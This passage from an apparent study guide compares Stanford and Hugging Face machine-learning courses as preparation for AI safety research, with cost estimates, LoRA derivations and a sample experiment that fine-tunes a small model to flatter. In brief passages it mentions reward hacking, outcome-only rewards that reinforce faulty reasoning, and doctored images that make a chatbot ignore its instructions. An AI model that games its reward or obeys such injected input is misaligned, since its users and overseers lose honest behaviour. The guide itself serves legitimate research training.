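- **DPO** requires students to create the rejected answers themselves, since the datasets contain only good examples. They can have a weaker model write them or damage the good ones, for instance by shuffling lines.

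According to the handout, the rejected answers have to be realistic. A model trained to prefer sonnets over shuffled sonnets may learn only to keep lines in order.

Someone who has already reproduced GPT-2 with Karpathy could skip the first half and start with the second, where students have to choose their own comparisons and explain the results, which is most of what the graders look for. *my nlp journey*, a self-learner's blog, gives a good reason to stay with an old model. So many people have reimplemented GPT-2 that when the code doesn't work, the student has almost certainly made a mistake, and explanations are easy to find.

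### The sample tasks after each course

CS224n is better preparation for steering than CS231n. Like Karpathy's students, those who complete its project can steer a GPT-2 whose code they know well, but they still need to learn hooks to steer other people's models. They also have to find the last real token of each sentence in a batch of unequal lengths, which is another form of the padding problem. CS231n's lecture on visualizing networks explains how to find what an image network responds to, but those methods produce pictures and need some adapting for GPT-2.

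Both courses teach the training loop thoroughly. For fine-tuning, CS224n adds LoRA, a session on Hugging Face's library, a judge model and practice at finding the judge's biases. It covers more of the flattery experiment than any other course discussed so far, though its students would still need to learn the statistics and how to format chat data. CS231n students would need to learn nearly everything specific to language models.

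The two courses are more alike in how they prepare students to read a loss function. CS231n students derive the softmax gradient and meet KL divergence in the lecture on variational autoencoders, a kind of generative model. CS224n students differentiate both softmax and the logistic function in assignment 2, and the project handout gives the DPO loss and defines each symbol. The written questions in both courses give students practice with equations, which Howard's and Karpathy's students don't get.

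### Learning without feedback

People who aren't enrolled miss less help with code than they might expect. CS224n's teaching assistants don't look at enrolled students' code for assignments 3 and 4 or for the project, and the tests are public. Stanford's *Assignments* has a similar rule for CS231n.

The bigger loss is that nobody criticises the plan. Before they begin, CS224n teams submit a proposal worth 8% of the grade, and a mentor comments on it. CS231n students had three weekly check-ins in May 2026. Yang says that weak proposals usually fail because the team has no realistic way to get data or evaluate the work, or has left out baselines. A student working alone can easily make these mistakes, for example by spending three weeks training a model on flattery before discovering that no available test measures it.

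A self-learner can recover part of this by writing the proposal anyway. It should be three or four pages long and cover a summary of one key paper, the data, the baseline, the evaluation and a halfway goal, and somebody else should read it before any training starts. Stanford's *Project Awards* lists prize-winning projects, and reports from earlier years are online, so students can compare their plans with finished work. CS224n's policy of letting students discuss a problem with a chatbot but not ask it for the answer is also sensible for people working alone.

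### If there is time for only a few lectures

Five CS224n lectures cover most of what the sample tasks require: transformers, post-training, efficient adaptation, evaluation, and projects. Yang's lecture on projects also explains how to keep training and test data apart. At 80 minutes each, the five lectures take under seven hours. Assignment 3 and the judge exercise in assignment 4 are more useful than any further lectures. People who have never derived a gradient should add CS231n's lecture on backpropagation and the softmax notebook from its first assignment. Anyone who plans to take CS336, Stanford's course on building a language model from scratch, should do all of CS224n, since CS336 lists it as preparation.

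CS231n is still the better choice for research on models that work with images or video. CS224n has one guest lecture on multimodal models, while CS231n covers how networks represent images, how CLIP-style training connects pictures to text, and how diffusion models generate images. It also teaches adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a doctored picture can make a chatbot ignore its instructions needs that background, and would benefit from CS231n's lectures 8, 9 and 16 along with CS224n's lectures on post-training and evaluation.

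## Stanford's CS336, building a language model from scratch

Students in CS336, Language Modeling from Scratch, start with an empty folder and write the tokenizer, transformer, optimizer and training loop themselves, whereas CS224n students fill in the missing parts of a partly written GPT-2. Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto taught the latest edition of CS336 from 30 March to 3 June 2026, and the lecture recordings are on YouTube. *[course] stanford cs336 spring 2025*, a learner's page, quotes Liang's reason for the course, that researchers are becoming detached from the technical details of how language models work.

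Students taking Stanford's CS336 need proficiency in Python, strong familiarity with PyTorch, and some knowledge of computer systems, such as the difference between fast and slow memory. They also need college calculus, linear algebra, basic probability and a machine learning course such as CS224n. The staff provide little starter code and warn that students will write at least ten times as much code as in other classes.

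### The five assignments

| Assignment | What students build | Safety work that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basics | A tokenizer, a transformer, an optimizer and a training loop | Interpretability; experiments that train small models from scratch |
| 2. Systems | A fast attention routine and training across several GPUs | Training experiments on large models |
| 3. Scaling | A formula that predicts a large model's loss from small runs | Forecasting; judging whether a small-model result will hold at scale |
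| 4. Data | A pipeline that turns raw web pages into training text | Keeping dangerous material or test questions out of training data |
| 5. Alignment and reasoning RL | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an existing model | Studying what post-training teaches a model |

*CS336 Assignment 1 (basics)* (2026) bars students from using PyTorch's ready-made layers, loss functions and optimizers. Students train a model with about 17 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model's design is closer to current open-weight models than GPT-2's is. For example, it encodes each token's position by rotating the queries and keys, and its feed-forward step uses SwiGLU, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another passes through.

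Once the model works, students do separate runs in which they remove the normalization, move it to where the original 2017 transformer had it, drop the position information, or replace SwiGLU with a simpler function. *CS336* (2026), a learner's lecture notes, gives SwiGLU as an example of a design choice that researchers can so far justify only by experiment. Interpretability researchers use the same method when they switch off an attention head and measure the loss. Students also hand in a log of everything they tried. In steering research, such a log makes it harder to report the one attempt that worked and forget the 59 that failed.

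A good laptop is enough for much of this. On an Apple M4 Max, the staff's code trains on 41 million tokens in 36 minutes and reaches a held-out loss of 1.80 (a perplexity of about 6.0). The target for students with a rented GPU is 1.45 (about 4.3). The difference shows in the generated text, where the staff's sample from the laptop model includes a girl who "had a tooth that she loved very much".

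In assignment 2, students write FlashAttention, which calculates attention in blocks so that the GPU never has to store the whole table of scores. For a 16,384-token text, one head's table has 268 million entries, or about 0.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Students then spread training over several GPUs. Few people will need either skill for the three sample tasks, but anyone who runs reinforcement learning on a large model will have to deal with attention's memory use and training across several GPUs.

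Assignment 4 starts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Students extract the text, filter out poor-quality pages, harmful content and personal information, and remove duplicates. Safety researchers who want a model that never learned something dangerous face the same filtering problem. Suppose 1% of a million pages are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 9,000 harmful pages and 49,500 harmless ones, and leaves 1,000 harmful pages in. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also remove more good text, and measuring how much that hurts the model requires a training run.

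### Estimating the cost of a training run

CS336 teaches students to work out what a run will cost before they start it. The rule of thumb, which appears in *CS336 Lecture 2*, a learner's notes on the 2025 edition, is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

Farhadi and Pratt (2026) teach the same rule at the University of Washington. The 6 comes from matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it needs one matrix multiplication of the same size to compute the gradients for the weights and another to pass the gradient to the previous layer.

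For GPT-2 Small and one billion tokens, the rule gives

$$6 \times (1.24 \times 10^8) \times 10^9 \approx 7.4 \times 10^{17}.$$

A GPU that sustains $10^{15}$ operations a second would finish in 744 seconds, or about 12 minutes. The course page lists rental prices for one B200, a recent Nvidia GPU, as of 28 March 2026.

| Provider | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| RunPod | $4.99 | $1.03 |
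| Nebius | $5.50 | $1.14 |
| Modal | $6.25 | $1.29 |
| Lambda Labs | $6.69 | $1.38 |
| Together (at least 8 GPUs) | $7.49 | $1.55 |

Nebius also rents B200s for $3.05 an hour if the customer lets it interrupt the job, which lowers the cost of the run to $0.63. The older H100 rents for less but is slower, so the run costs about the same or slightly more. The run takes about 31 minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak speed, the share that *LLM training* assumes. It would cost between $1.04 and $1.72 at the prices Stanford CS336 (2025) listed in June 2025.

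The weak point of the estimate is the assumed sustained speed. *VRAM Estimation* puts a B200's peak at $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, so the calculation assumes 44% of peak. Assignment 1's main run trains 17 million parameters on 328 million tokens, which by the rule should take 33 seconds at the same speed, but the staff tell students to expect 20 to 30 minutes. That implies around 1% of peak speed, probably because such a small model can't keep a large GPU busy and because the time includes loading data, testing and saving. GPT-2 Small is bigger and should do better, but a student would be wise to time 100 steps of the real program and estimate the total from that.

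The rule also leaves out the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text, which for GPT-2 Small adds about 4% at 256 tokens of context and 15% at 1,024. It covers a single successful run, excluding failed attempts and the search for a learning rate. It doesn't account for memory either, so a model that needs little compute on paper may not fit on the GPU.

A cheap run does not guarantee a good model. According to a guide from the research group EleutherAI, about 20 tokens per parameter is the most efficient use of a computing budget, but one billion tokens is only eight per parameter for GPT-2 Small. EleutherAI also advises against training a language model of any size on fewer than 200 billion tokens, since the results are usually poor. Training GPT-2 Small on that many would take 41 hours at the assumed speed and cost about $206 at RunPod's price.

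Assignment 3 applies the rule in reverse, starting from a fixed budget. With $7.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, a student can train 62 million parameters on two billion tokens, 124 million on one billion, or 248 million on half a billion. Researchers train several such models, find which has the lowest loss, and repeat this at larger budgets to learn how the best size grows. At 20 tokens per parameter, the budget above would go to a model of about 79 million parameters trained on 1.6 billion tokens. Forecasters use fits like these to predict the loss of models not yet trained. The fits predict loss much better than they predict behaviour, which is what safety researchers usually care about.

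The same arithmetic can show that an experiment would take too long to run. An exercise in assignment 1 asks how long it would take to train GPT-2 XL on one H100 for 400,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each, at half the chip's speed for a particular number format. By the rule, it would take about six months.

### What "alignment" means in assignment 5

In the required part of assignment 5, students train a model to solve mathematics problems. Stanford CS336's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) has them start with Qwen 2.5 Math, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, because the models from their earlier assignments are far too weak to reason. They measure its accuracy on competition problems and then try three ways to improve it. The 2026 course page describes the assignment in the same terms.

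1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.
2. In expert iteration, the model writes many solutions itself, a program keeps those that end in the right answer, and the student fine-tunes the model on them.
3. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and training favours the ones that score better than the group's average.

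If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, each counts as zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The reward program checks only the final answer and its format, so a solution that reaches the correct answer by luck, despite faulty reasoning, receives the full reward. Expert iteration then trains the model to imitate that solution. Safety researchers worry about the same weakness in the training of far more capable models.

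The handout also has a useful lesson about baselines. Students use a prompt that tells the model to put its reasoning and its answer between markers, and the staff admit that this prompt isn't the best one. Given only the question, the model does about as well before any reinforcement learning as it does with the structured prompt after more than 100 steps. Someone who tested only the structured prompt would credit the training with an improvement that a different prompt achieves without any training. Students are required to run this comparison later in the assignment.

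*CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025), an optional second part, covers chat models and safety. Students fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on general instructions mixed with safety examples, then train it with direct preference optimization (DPO). They test its knowledge, arithmetic, chat quality and responses to harmful requests. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges whether each response is safe, and students read ten that it marked unsafe and say where they disagree. The larger model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the safety test needs two GPUs with more than 80 gigabytes of memory apiece.

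The optional part also treats each instruction and its answer as one continuous document, so the model learns to predict the instructions as well as the answers. The student would need to change that for the flattery experiment.

The required exercises have little to do with alignment as safety researchers use the word. A model that gets better at competition mathematics is more capable, but its aims may be no better. UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) is closer to the safety researchers' meaning because it is about aligning the objectives and behaviour of AI systems with human values. CS336 had a somewhat different emphasis at first. Stanford CS336 (2024) describes an assignment in which students annotated instruction data and used reinforcement learning from human feedback to align the model.

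Even the course seems to be using the word "alignment" less. In 2025 all three lectures on post-training had it in their titles, but in 2026 only one lecture did, on multimodal models. New York University's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) reuses the assignment under the title "Reasoning RL".

The lectures are more relevant to safety than the required exercises are. According to *CS336 Lecture 16*, notes on the 2025 edition, one lecture covers reward hacking, in which a model's score keeps rising though people no longer like its answers any better, and the tendency of models to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. A student who wants to do safety work should do the optional part and treat the required part as training in method.

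### The rule on AI tools

Students may ask a chatbot conceptual questions about language models or look up how a function works, but they may not use AI to write any part of an assignment. The ban covers coding agents such as Claude Code. The 2026 handout also lists AI autocomplete as forbidden, but a few lines later it only strongly encourages students to turn autocomplete off.

The staff's reason is that AI can now solve many parts of the assignments on its own, so students who use it find it harder to engage with the material. Earlier students told the staff that turning off autocomplete helped.

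The staff have also written instructions for AI tools. Stanford CS336's *AI Agent Guidelines for CS336 at Stanford* (2026) tells an agent to act as a teaching assistant, explaining and giving feedback without completing the work. According to AI Beat (2026), Claude Code loads the file automatically when a student opens the project. Students can delete the file, but for people studying alone, who aren't bound by an honour code, it is a convenient way to get hints without being handed the solution.

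### Time and money for people outside Stanford

One person with a full-time job worked through the 2025 materials in 12 weeks at about 16 hours a week, or roughly 190 hours.

| Assignment | Weeks |
|---|---|
| 1. Basics | 3 |
| 2. Systems | 3 |
| 3. Scaling | 1 at most |
| 4. Data | 2 |
| 5. Alignment, with the optional part | 3 |

This fits Stanford's estimate of 20 hours a week for its ten-week online version. The learner was out of practice with PyTorch at the start and found the programming harder than the mathematics, except in one part of GRPO. The work took up most evenings and at least one day of each weekend. Another learner planned to spend about ten hours a week. At that pace, the same total would take more than four months. Both learners were keen enough to write about the course, and the first finished it, so a typical newcomer may well need longer.

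The learner who finished spent $353 on rented GPUs, but $150 to $200 of that went to side experiments. The staff allow 17 B200-hours for the experiments in Assignment 1, 10 of them for a competition to get the lowest loss in a 45-minute run. The other seven hours cost about $35 at RunPod's price. Modal gives users $30 of free computing a month, enough for nearly five hours. The staff recommend finding bugs on a CPU and renting a GPU only for the full run.

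Some parts of the course are harder for people outside Stanford. Only Stanford students could use the training service for assignment 3, so the learner spent the week reading about scaling laws and running a few small experiments. The mathematics dataset in assignment 5 is also unavailable because of a copyright claim, but the handout suggests substitutes, including GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The handouts, starter files and tests are all public, so outsiders can check most of their code.

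### Who needs it

Some safety researchers study how training shapes a model, such as whether filtering the web text changes what the model will later help with, or when in pretraining it begins to flatter. To find out when flattery begins, a researcher has to save copies of the model throughout training and study them afterwards, and students write the code for saving and reloading in assignment 1. Research like this needs most of what CS336 teaches, and no other course covered so far teaches it in such depth. Completing the course is also good evidence for safety employers who value the ability to implement a paper, because students implement the FlashAttention, AdamW and GRPO papers.

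CS336 teaches more than anyone needs for work on evaluations. Someone who tests whether a model deceives its users will work with finished models, and is better off spending 190 hours on designing tests and learning statistics. The lectures on evaluation and data are still worth watching, since they take about four hours and test questions often end up in the training data.

Most interpretability researchers don't need the whole course. Nanda limits learning the basics to about 200 hours, and CS336 would take nearly all of that before the student had studied the internals of a trained model. Assignment 1 is still worth doing, though it takes a long time. Its normalization experiments are directly useful to anyone who adds vectors to a residual stream, because the position of the normalization determines what happens to the vector next.

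People who are unsure could do assignment 1 and then assignment 5 with its optional part. At the learner's pace, this would take about six weeks and 100 hours.

### The three Stanford courses by sample task

| Task | CS231n | CS224n | CS336 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a small model | Visualization methods for image networks, which need adapting | A GPT-2 that students partly wrote; practice with sentences of unequal length | A modern transformer that students wrote entirely; practice with padding only in assignment 5, where they mask everything except the answers |
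| Fine-tuning and measuring the change | The training loop | The training loop, LoRA and a judge model, but no required training of a chat model | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model; chat training and a safety judge if students do the optional part |
| Reading a training loss | The softmax gradient and KL divergence | The softmax and logistic gradients; the DPO loss in the project handout | Cross-entropy and GRPO written as code; DPO in the optional part |

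None of the three courses makes students change a pretrained model's activations, so they will need another source for a steering experiment. CS336 gives the most practice with fine-tuning, partly because students may not use a library's training tools. To get around memory limits, for example, they add up the gradients from 16 batches of two examples before each update, which works because PyTorch adds new gradients to the existing ones. But CS224n is quicker preparation for the flattery experiment, and its judge exercise is required.

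CS336 students also learn to read equations by turning the handout's formulas or pseudocode into working code. This takes much longer than deriving a gradient in CS231n's first assignment, and the CS224n project handout is enough for someone who only wants to follow the DPO loss.

Most people preparing for safety work on language models should take CS224n and go on to CS336 only if they want to train models from scratch or work on very large ones. Those who write PyTorch comfortably and have built a GPT by following Karpathy's tutorial could try the first assignment of CS336 directly. If they are still stuck on the tokenizer after a week, CS224n or Raschka's book would be a better use of the next month.

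## The Hugging Face courses and libraries

CS336 students may not use ready-made layers or training tools. Hugging Face's courses teach people to use those tools, which is how most newcomers will run a fine-tuning experiment. Hugging Face is a company whose website, the Hub, hosts open-weight models and datasets that anyone can download. It also maintains free Python libraries, and four of them do most of the work in the flattery experiment:

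- Transformers loads a model with its tokenizer and generates text.
- Datasets loads and reshapes the training examples.
- PEFT, short for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, adds small trainable parts to a frozen model.
- TRL runs post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

### The courses

The LLM Course began as a course on natural language processing and now focuses on large language models. According to Hugging Face's *Introduction*, it has 12 chapters, each meant to take six to eight hours, for a total of 72 to 96 hours. One of its writers, Sylvain Gugger, also co-wrote the fast.ai book. The ratings below are for someone preparing for safety work on language models.

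| Chapters | Subjects | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | How transformers work, using a pretrained model, fine-tuning it | Needed early |
| 4 | Sharing models on the Hub | Skippable |
| 5–8 | Datasets, tokenizers, classic language tasks | Useful later |
| 9 | Building demos | Skippable |
| 10 | Annotating datasets | Useful later |
| 11 | Chat templates, supervised fine-tuning, LoRA, evaluation | Needed early |
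| 12 | Reasoning models and GRPO | For work on reinforcement learning |

Chapter 3 is better than one would expect from a library course. Hugging Face's *Introduction* to the chapter lists both the ready-made `Trainer` and a training loop that students write themselves.

The shorter "smol course" covers only post-training. *Hugging Face A Smol Course* (2026), a blogger's copy, lists six teaching units: instruction tuning, evaluation, preference training such as DPO, vision-language models, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Each unit takes three to four hours, for a total of 18 to 24. The course assumes some PyTorch and a basic understanding of transformers. Hugging Face planned to release it between September and December 2025, but one copy of the outline lists only the first four units as released. The other two may have been released since.

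Hugging Face's *Learn* page also lists courses on AI agents, deep reinforcement learning, computer vision, audio and diffusion models. The Agents Course suits someone who plans to test models that take actions. The others have little relevance to the three sample tasks.

### Deriving LoRA

The LLM Course's lesson, Hugging Face's *LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)*, explains how to set LoRA up but not where its savings come from. In the earlier example, a rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix $W$ trained 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million. LoRA keeps $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

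$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ is a $4{,}096 \times 16$ matrix and $A$ is a $16 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, so each has 65,536 entries. For an input $x$, the layer computes $Wx + B(Ax)$. Multiplying by $A$ first reduces the input to 16 numbers, which $B$ expands back to 4,096, so the program never has to build the full-sized update during training.

$A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so before training the model behaves exactly like the original. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, the chain rule gives

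$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = GA^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^\top G.$$

On the first step, the gradient for $A$ is zero because $B$ is zero, but the gradient for $B$ generally isn't. That step changes $B$, and from then on both matrices change. If both had started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero and the model would never change.

In practice the update is $(\alpha/r)BA$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a setting that controls the update's strength. Hugging Face says $\alpha$ is usually twice the rank, but the code in the same lesson uses rank 6 with $\alpha = 8$, which multiplies the update by 1.33 instead of 2. A student who compares several ranks without adjusting $\alpha$ also changes this multiplier.

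The lesson also gives savings of about 90% in typical use and a factor of 10,000 for GPT-3, while the saving is 99.2% for the matrix above. The saving depends on the rank, the size of the matrices and how many of them get an adapter (the name for each added pair).

The main reason to use LoRA is that it saves memory. In the earlier calculation, ordinary training of a model with 3 billion parameters needed 48 gigabytes. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, and adapters with 1% as many parameters add about 0.5 gigabytes, including their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A model doesn't always learn as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, and Hugging Face publishes TRL scripts that compare the two on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

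### The flattery experiment, step by step

The smol course uses SmolLM3, Hugging Face's own model with 3 billion parameters, which is a good size for the flattery experiment. After the imports and the preparation of the data, the whole experiment fits on one screen:

```python
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype="auto", device_map="auto")

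lora = LoraConfig(r=16, lora_alpha=32, lora_dropout=0.05,
                  target_modules="all-linear", task_type="CAUSAL_LM")
trainer = SFTTrainer(model=model, args=SFTConfig(output_dir="flattery", seed=0),
                     train_dataset=examples, processing_class=tokenizer,
                     peft_config=lora)
trainer.train()

tuned = trainer.model.eval()          # switch dropout off
tokenizer.padding_side = "left"
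batch = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    test_prompts, add_generation_prompt=True, padding=True,
    return_dict=True, return_tensors="pt").to(tuned.device)

after = tuned.generate(**batch, do_sample=False, max_new_tokens=300)
with tuned.disable_adapter():         # the original model again
    before = tuned.generate(**batch, do_sample=False, max_new_tokens=300)
```

1. **Load the model and tokenizer.** The tokenizer comes with the model's chat template, a small program that turns a list of messages into text with the markers the model expects.
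2. **Apply the template to the 1,000 examples.** The trainer does this if each example stores the question as a prompt and the flattering answer as its completion. In that format it also computes the loss on the answer alone.
3. **Attach LoRA.** The `lora` settings choose the rank, the strength, the dropout and the layers that get adapters.
4. **Train.** With batches of eight, one pass through the data takes 125 updates. The student should also hold back some poetry questions and watch their loss.
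5. **Generate answers to the held-out prompts.** The template must now end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
6. **Compare with the original model.** Because LoRA never touched the original weights, switching the adapter off brings the original model back. Both versions receive exactly the same input, and the student needs memory for only one model.

Students following the LoRA lesson will probably have to change its code, because it passes the maximum text length directly to `SFTTrainer` and TRL has since moved that setting into the configuration.

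A judge model then marks each answer as flattering or not, ideally without knowing which version wrote it. The two sets of answers share their prompts, so the student can count the prompts on which the verdict changed. Suppose flattery rises from 80 of 200 prompts to 100, because 30 answers became flattering and 10 stopped being so. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 10 - (30-10)^2/200}}{200} \approx 0.031,$$

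and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 percentage points. Treating the samples as independent gave 0.3 to 19.7 points for the same ten-point rise. The better analysis costs nothing, but the trainer does not produce it.

### Mistakes that don't raise an error

Every line of that script can run without an error while the experiment is wrong. The best-known cause is the chat template. The Transformers guide *Chat templates* shows two chat models, fine-tuned from the same Mistral base model, that use completely different markers. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes a model drastically worse. A student who makes this mistake might blame the fine-tuning for the drop in performance.

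*Chat Templates*, a lesson in Hugging Face's LLM Course, has a similar warning, but some of the examples next to it are wrong. One leaves out the marker that ends the user's last message. Another places the user's greeting after the reply to it and drops the final question. The lesson also attributes Zephyr's markers to Llama 3, a different model. Students are better off printing what the tokenizer produces than copying anything by hand.

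Duplicating special tokens is a subtler error. Some tokenizers add a marker at the start of any text, and the template may already have added one. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a lesson in the smol course, lists this as a pitfall, but its debugging function turns the conversation into text and then tokenizes it without the option that prevents the duplicate. Raschka points out in *why prompt templates matter* that the duplication happens silently. Formatting and tokenizing in one call, as in the script above, avoids it.

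SmolLM3's template can also add text that the student never wrote. In the smol course's example with tools, the formatted prompt includes the current date and a line that turns on the model's reasoning mode. If the student tests the original model on Monday and the fine-tuned one on Thursday, the two models' prompts will contain different dates. The lesson's simpler examples show neither the date nor the reasoning line, so a reader could easily miss this.

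| Mistake | Effect | Quick check | Warning in the lessons on templates and LoRA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | Worse answers from one or both models | Print the formatted text | Yes |
| Doubled special tokens | Input unlike the training data | Print the first few tokens | Yes |
| No marker for the assistant's turn | The model may continue the user's message | Read the raw output | Yes |
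| Date or reasoning mode in the template | Different prompts on different days | Save the formatted prompts | Visible in an example, without a warning |
| Padding on the wrong side | The model continues from filler tokens | Run a prompt alone and in a batch | No |
| Hidden-state index off by one | A steering vector goes in at the wrong layer | Compare with what a hook records | No |
| Dropout left on | Random noise in the answers | Run a prompt twice without sampling | No |

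Padding on the right is harmless in training, because the real tokens can't attend to the filler after them and the loss excludes it. In generation, the next token goes after the last position, so the filler has to be on the left. Transformers usually prints a warning when a batch is padded on the right during generation, but it is easy to overlook in a long log. No warning appears if a student studying activations takes position −1 from a right-padded batch and gets a filler token for every prompt shorter than the longest one.

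The index problem comes from how Transformers returns the residual stream. It returns 13 arrays for GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, because entry 0 is the stream before the first layer. Entry 6 is therefore the output of the sixth layer, which the code calls layer 5 because Python counts from zero. A student who records entry 6 and then adds the vector at the output of the code's layer 6 is adding it one layer too late. The effect may be weaker than it should be, and the student can't tell why from the result.

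The LoRA lesson recommends dropout to prevent overfitting but doesn't mention switching it off before testing. `model.eval()` switches it off, but the `Trainer` doesn't call it when training ends. In the flattery comparison, leaving dropout on would add noise only to the fine-tuned model's answers, because disabling the adapter to test the original model also removes the adapter's dropout.

### Evaluation and experimental design

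*Evaluation*, the lesson on testing a fine-tuned model in Hugging Face's LLM Course, mostly surveys benchmarks. It mentions that judge models have biases and that crowd-voting sites focus more on helpfulness than safety. Its practical example uses the lighteval library, also from Hugging Face, to test a model on medical questions from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice benchmark.

The example output shows 45% accuracy in anatomy with a standard error of 11.4 points. That error fits a test of only 20 questions and gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 67%. Guessing would score 25%, so the result doesn't rule out that the model knows no anatomy. The lesson includes the standard errors but doesn't explain how to use them. Neither course's outline includes a lesson on choosing baselines, repeating training runs or deciding how many prompts a test needs, so students still need Ng's third course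 and a statistics text.

Inspect, created by the UK's AI Security Institute, is more useful for safety evaluations. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver that obtains the model's answers and a scorer that grades them, and it saves full transcripts for the researcher to read. The LLM Course doesn't teach Inspect. The *Quick Tour* for Hugging Face's lighteval library now recommends evaluating models with a command that runs on Inspect, but the course still uses an older command.

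In the LM Evaluation Harness, another widely used program, the chat template is a command-line option, so someone who leaves it out tests a chat model on plain text. This alone could lead two researchers to report different scores for the same model. If a paper gives only the benchmark's name, readers can't tell which score to compare against.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

The two courses teach students to load, train and run models. Neither outline has a unit on interpretability, so a student who finishes both still can't do the steering exercise. There are three usual ways to access the activations.

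PyTorch's hooks work on any model from the Hub without an extra library, but the student has to know each layer's name and output format, which vary between models. TransformerLens gives many models the same layer names, so the same analysis code runs on all of them. Its traditional loading function adjusts the weights in ways that shift some activations without changing the predictions. A vector computed in TransformerLens may therefore not match the same model's activations in Transformers, and a student who moves between the two should load the model without that processing. With nnsight, researchers write ordinary Python inside a block that runs the model, and can read or replace any intermediate value. It wraps the original model instead of reimplementing it, which makes it convenient for new open-weight models.

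TransformerLens is the easiest of these to learn for a beginner working on GPT-2 Small. Hooks are still worth an afternoon of study, because the two libraries will eventually fail on an unusual model.

Research areas use different combinations of tools, and the quickest way to find out which ones matter in an area is to open the code for two or three of its recent papers. The `import` lines at the top of each file show the libraries. If they include `trl` and `peft`, the experiment probably fine-tunes an open-weight model with the steps above. Code that imports `transformer_lens` or `nnsight` works on activations, and `inspect_ai` is the package name for Inspect. The repository's list of requirements often gives exact version numbers, and installing those versions makes a result easier to reproduce because defaults change.

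### Fluency and understanding

There are strong reasons to rely on libraries. Thousands of people use TRL's trainer and report its bugs, while only the student has tested a handwritten loop. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment more easily when it uses standard parts. A study of flattery contributes its data and measurements, so writing another optimizer would add little.

The danger of the libraries is how much they hide. Hugging Face tells smol course students that, with the simplest way to chat with a model, "you won't even need to know the chat template format". That is reasonable advice for someone building a product, but a researcher needs to know the format because the template is part of the experiment.

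The training loss is another example. If a student stores each conversation as one list of messages, TRL usually computes the loss on all of it by default, including the user's questions. If the student splits the same conversations into prompts and completions, TRL computes the loss only on the answers. Both runs finish normally and both loss curves fall, but the first also trains the model to write the questions. Students can check by printing the labels for one batch, where −100 marks ignored positions by PyTorch convention. Someone who has written a masked loss by hand will think to do this, but someone who has only called the trainer probably won't.

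It makes sense to build one small transformer first, with Karpathy's videos or Raschka's book, and to use libraries for nearly everything afterwards. People who have done that can go straight to units 1 to 3 of the smol course, which take 9 to 12 hours. Those who have never loaded a pretrained model should start with chapters 1, 2, 3 and 11 of the LLM Course, which take 24 to 32 hours. CS336 graduates need neither and can begin with the quick start in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, which trains a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on a chat dataset, then read the lessons on templates before changing the data.

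## What carries over from courses designed before transformers

Hugging Face's libraries assume the model is a transformer, but many people who turn to safety work learned machine learning from older material, such as a university course on image recognition or a textbook from 2016. Some teachers still start with this material. Farhadi and Pratt spend the first three weeks of their 2026 course on linear classifiers, regularization, backpropagation, convolutional networks and normalization. Convolutional networks slide small pattern detectors across an image, so the same weights can detect an edge anywhere in it.

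### Sorting the old syllabus

The verdicts below are for someone preparing to run experiments on language models.

| Topic | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Keep | PyTorch uses the same procedure on transformers |
| Optimizers and learning rates | Keep | Adam and its variant AdamW still train most language models |
| Cross-entropy | Keep | It is the loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and DPO's loss has the same form |
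| Held-out data and baselines | Keep | The flattery comparison means nothing without them |
| Debugging habits | Keep | Checking the starting loss and memorising one batch work on any network |
| Residual connections | Keep | They come from image networks and became the residual stream |
| Word vectors | Keep | Steering and probing use the same arithmetic |
| Normalization | Adapt | Transformers normalize along a different dimension |
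| Regularization | Adapt | It matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining |
| Recurrent networks | Adapt | The training objective survives, but the design mostly doesn't |
| Tests on independent data | Adapt | Somebody else chose the pretraining data |
| Support vector machines | Skip | They need ready-made features, and a simpler classifier works for probes |
| Hand-made features | Skip | Networks learn their own |
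| Most convolutional designs | Skip | They answer questions about images |

Batch normalization depends on the other examples in the batch, so after training the network switches to averages it stored during training. Batch normalization suits image classifiers, which process batches of equal-sized pictures. Transformers use layer normalization instead because texts differ in length and a chatbot may be answering only one person.

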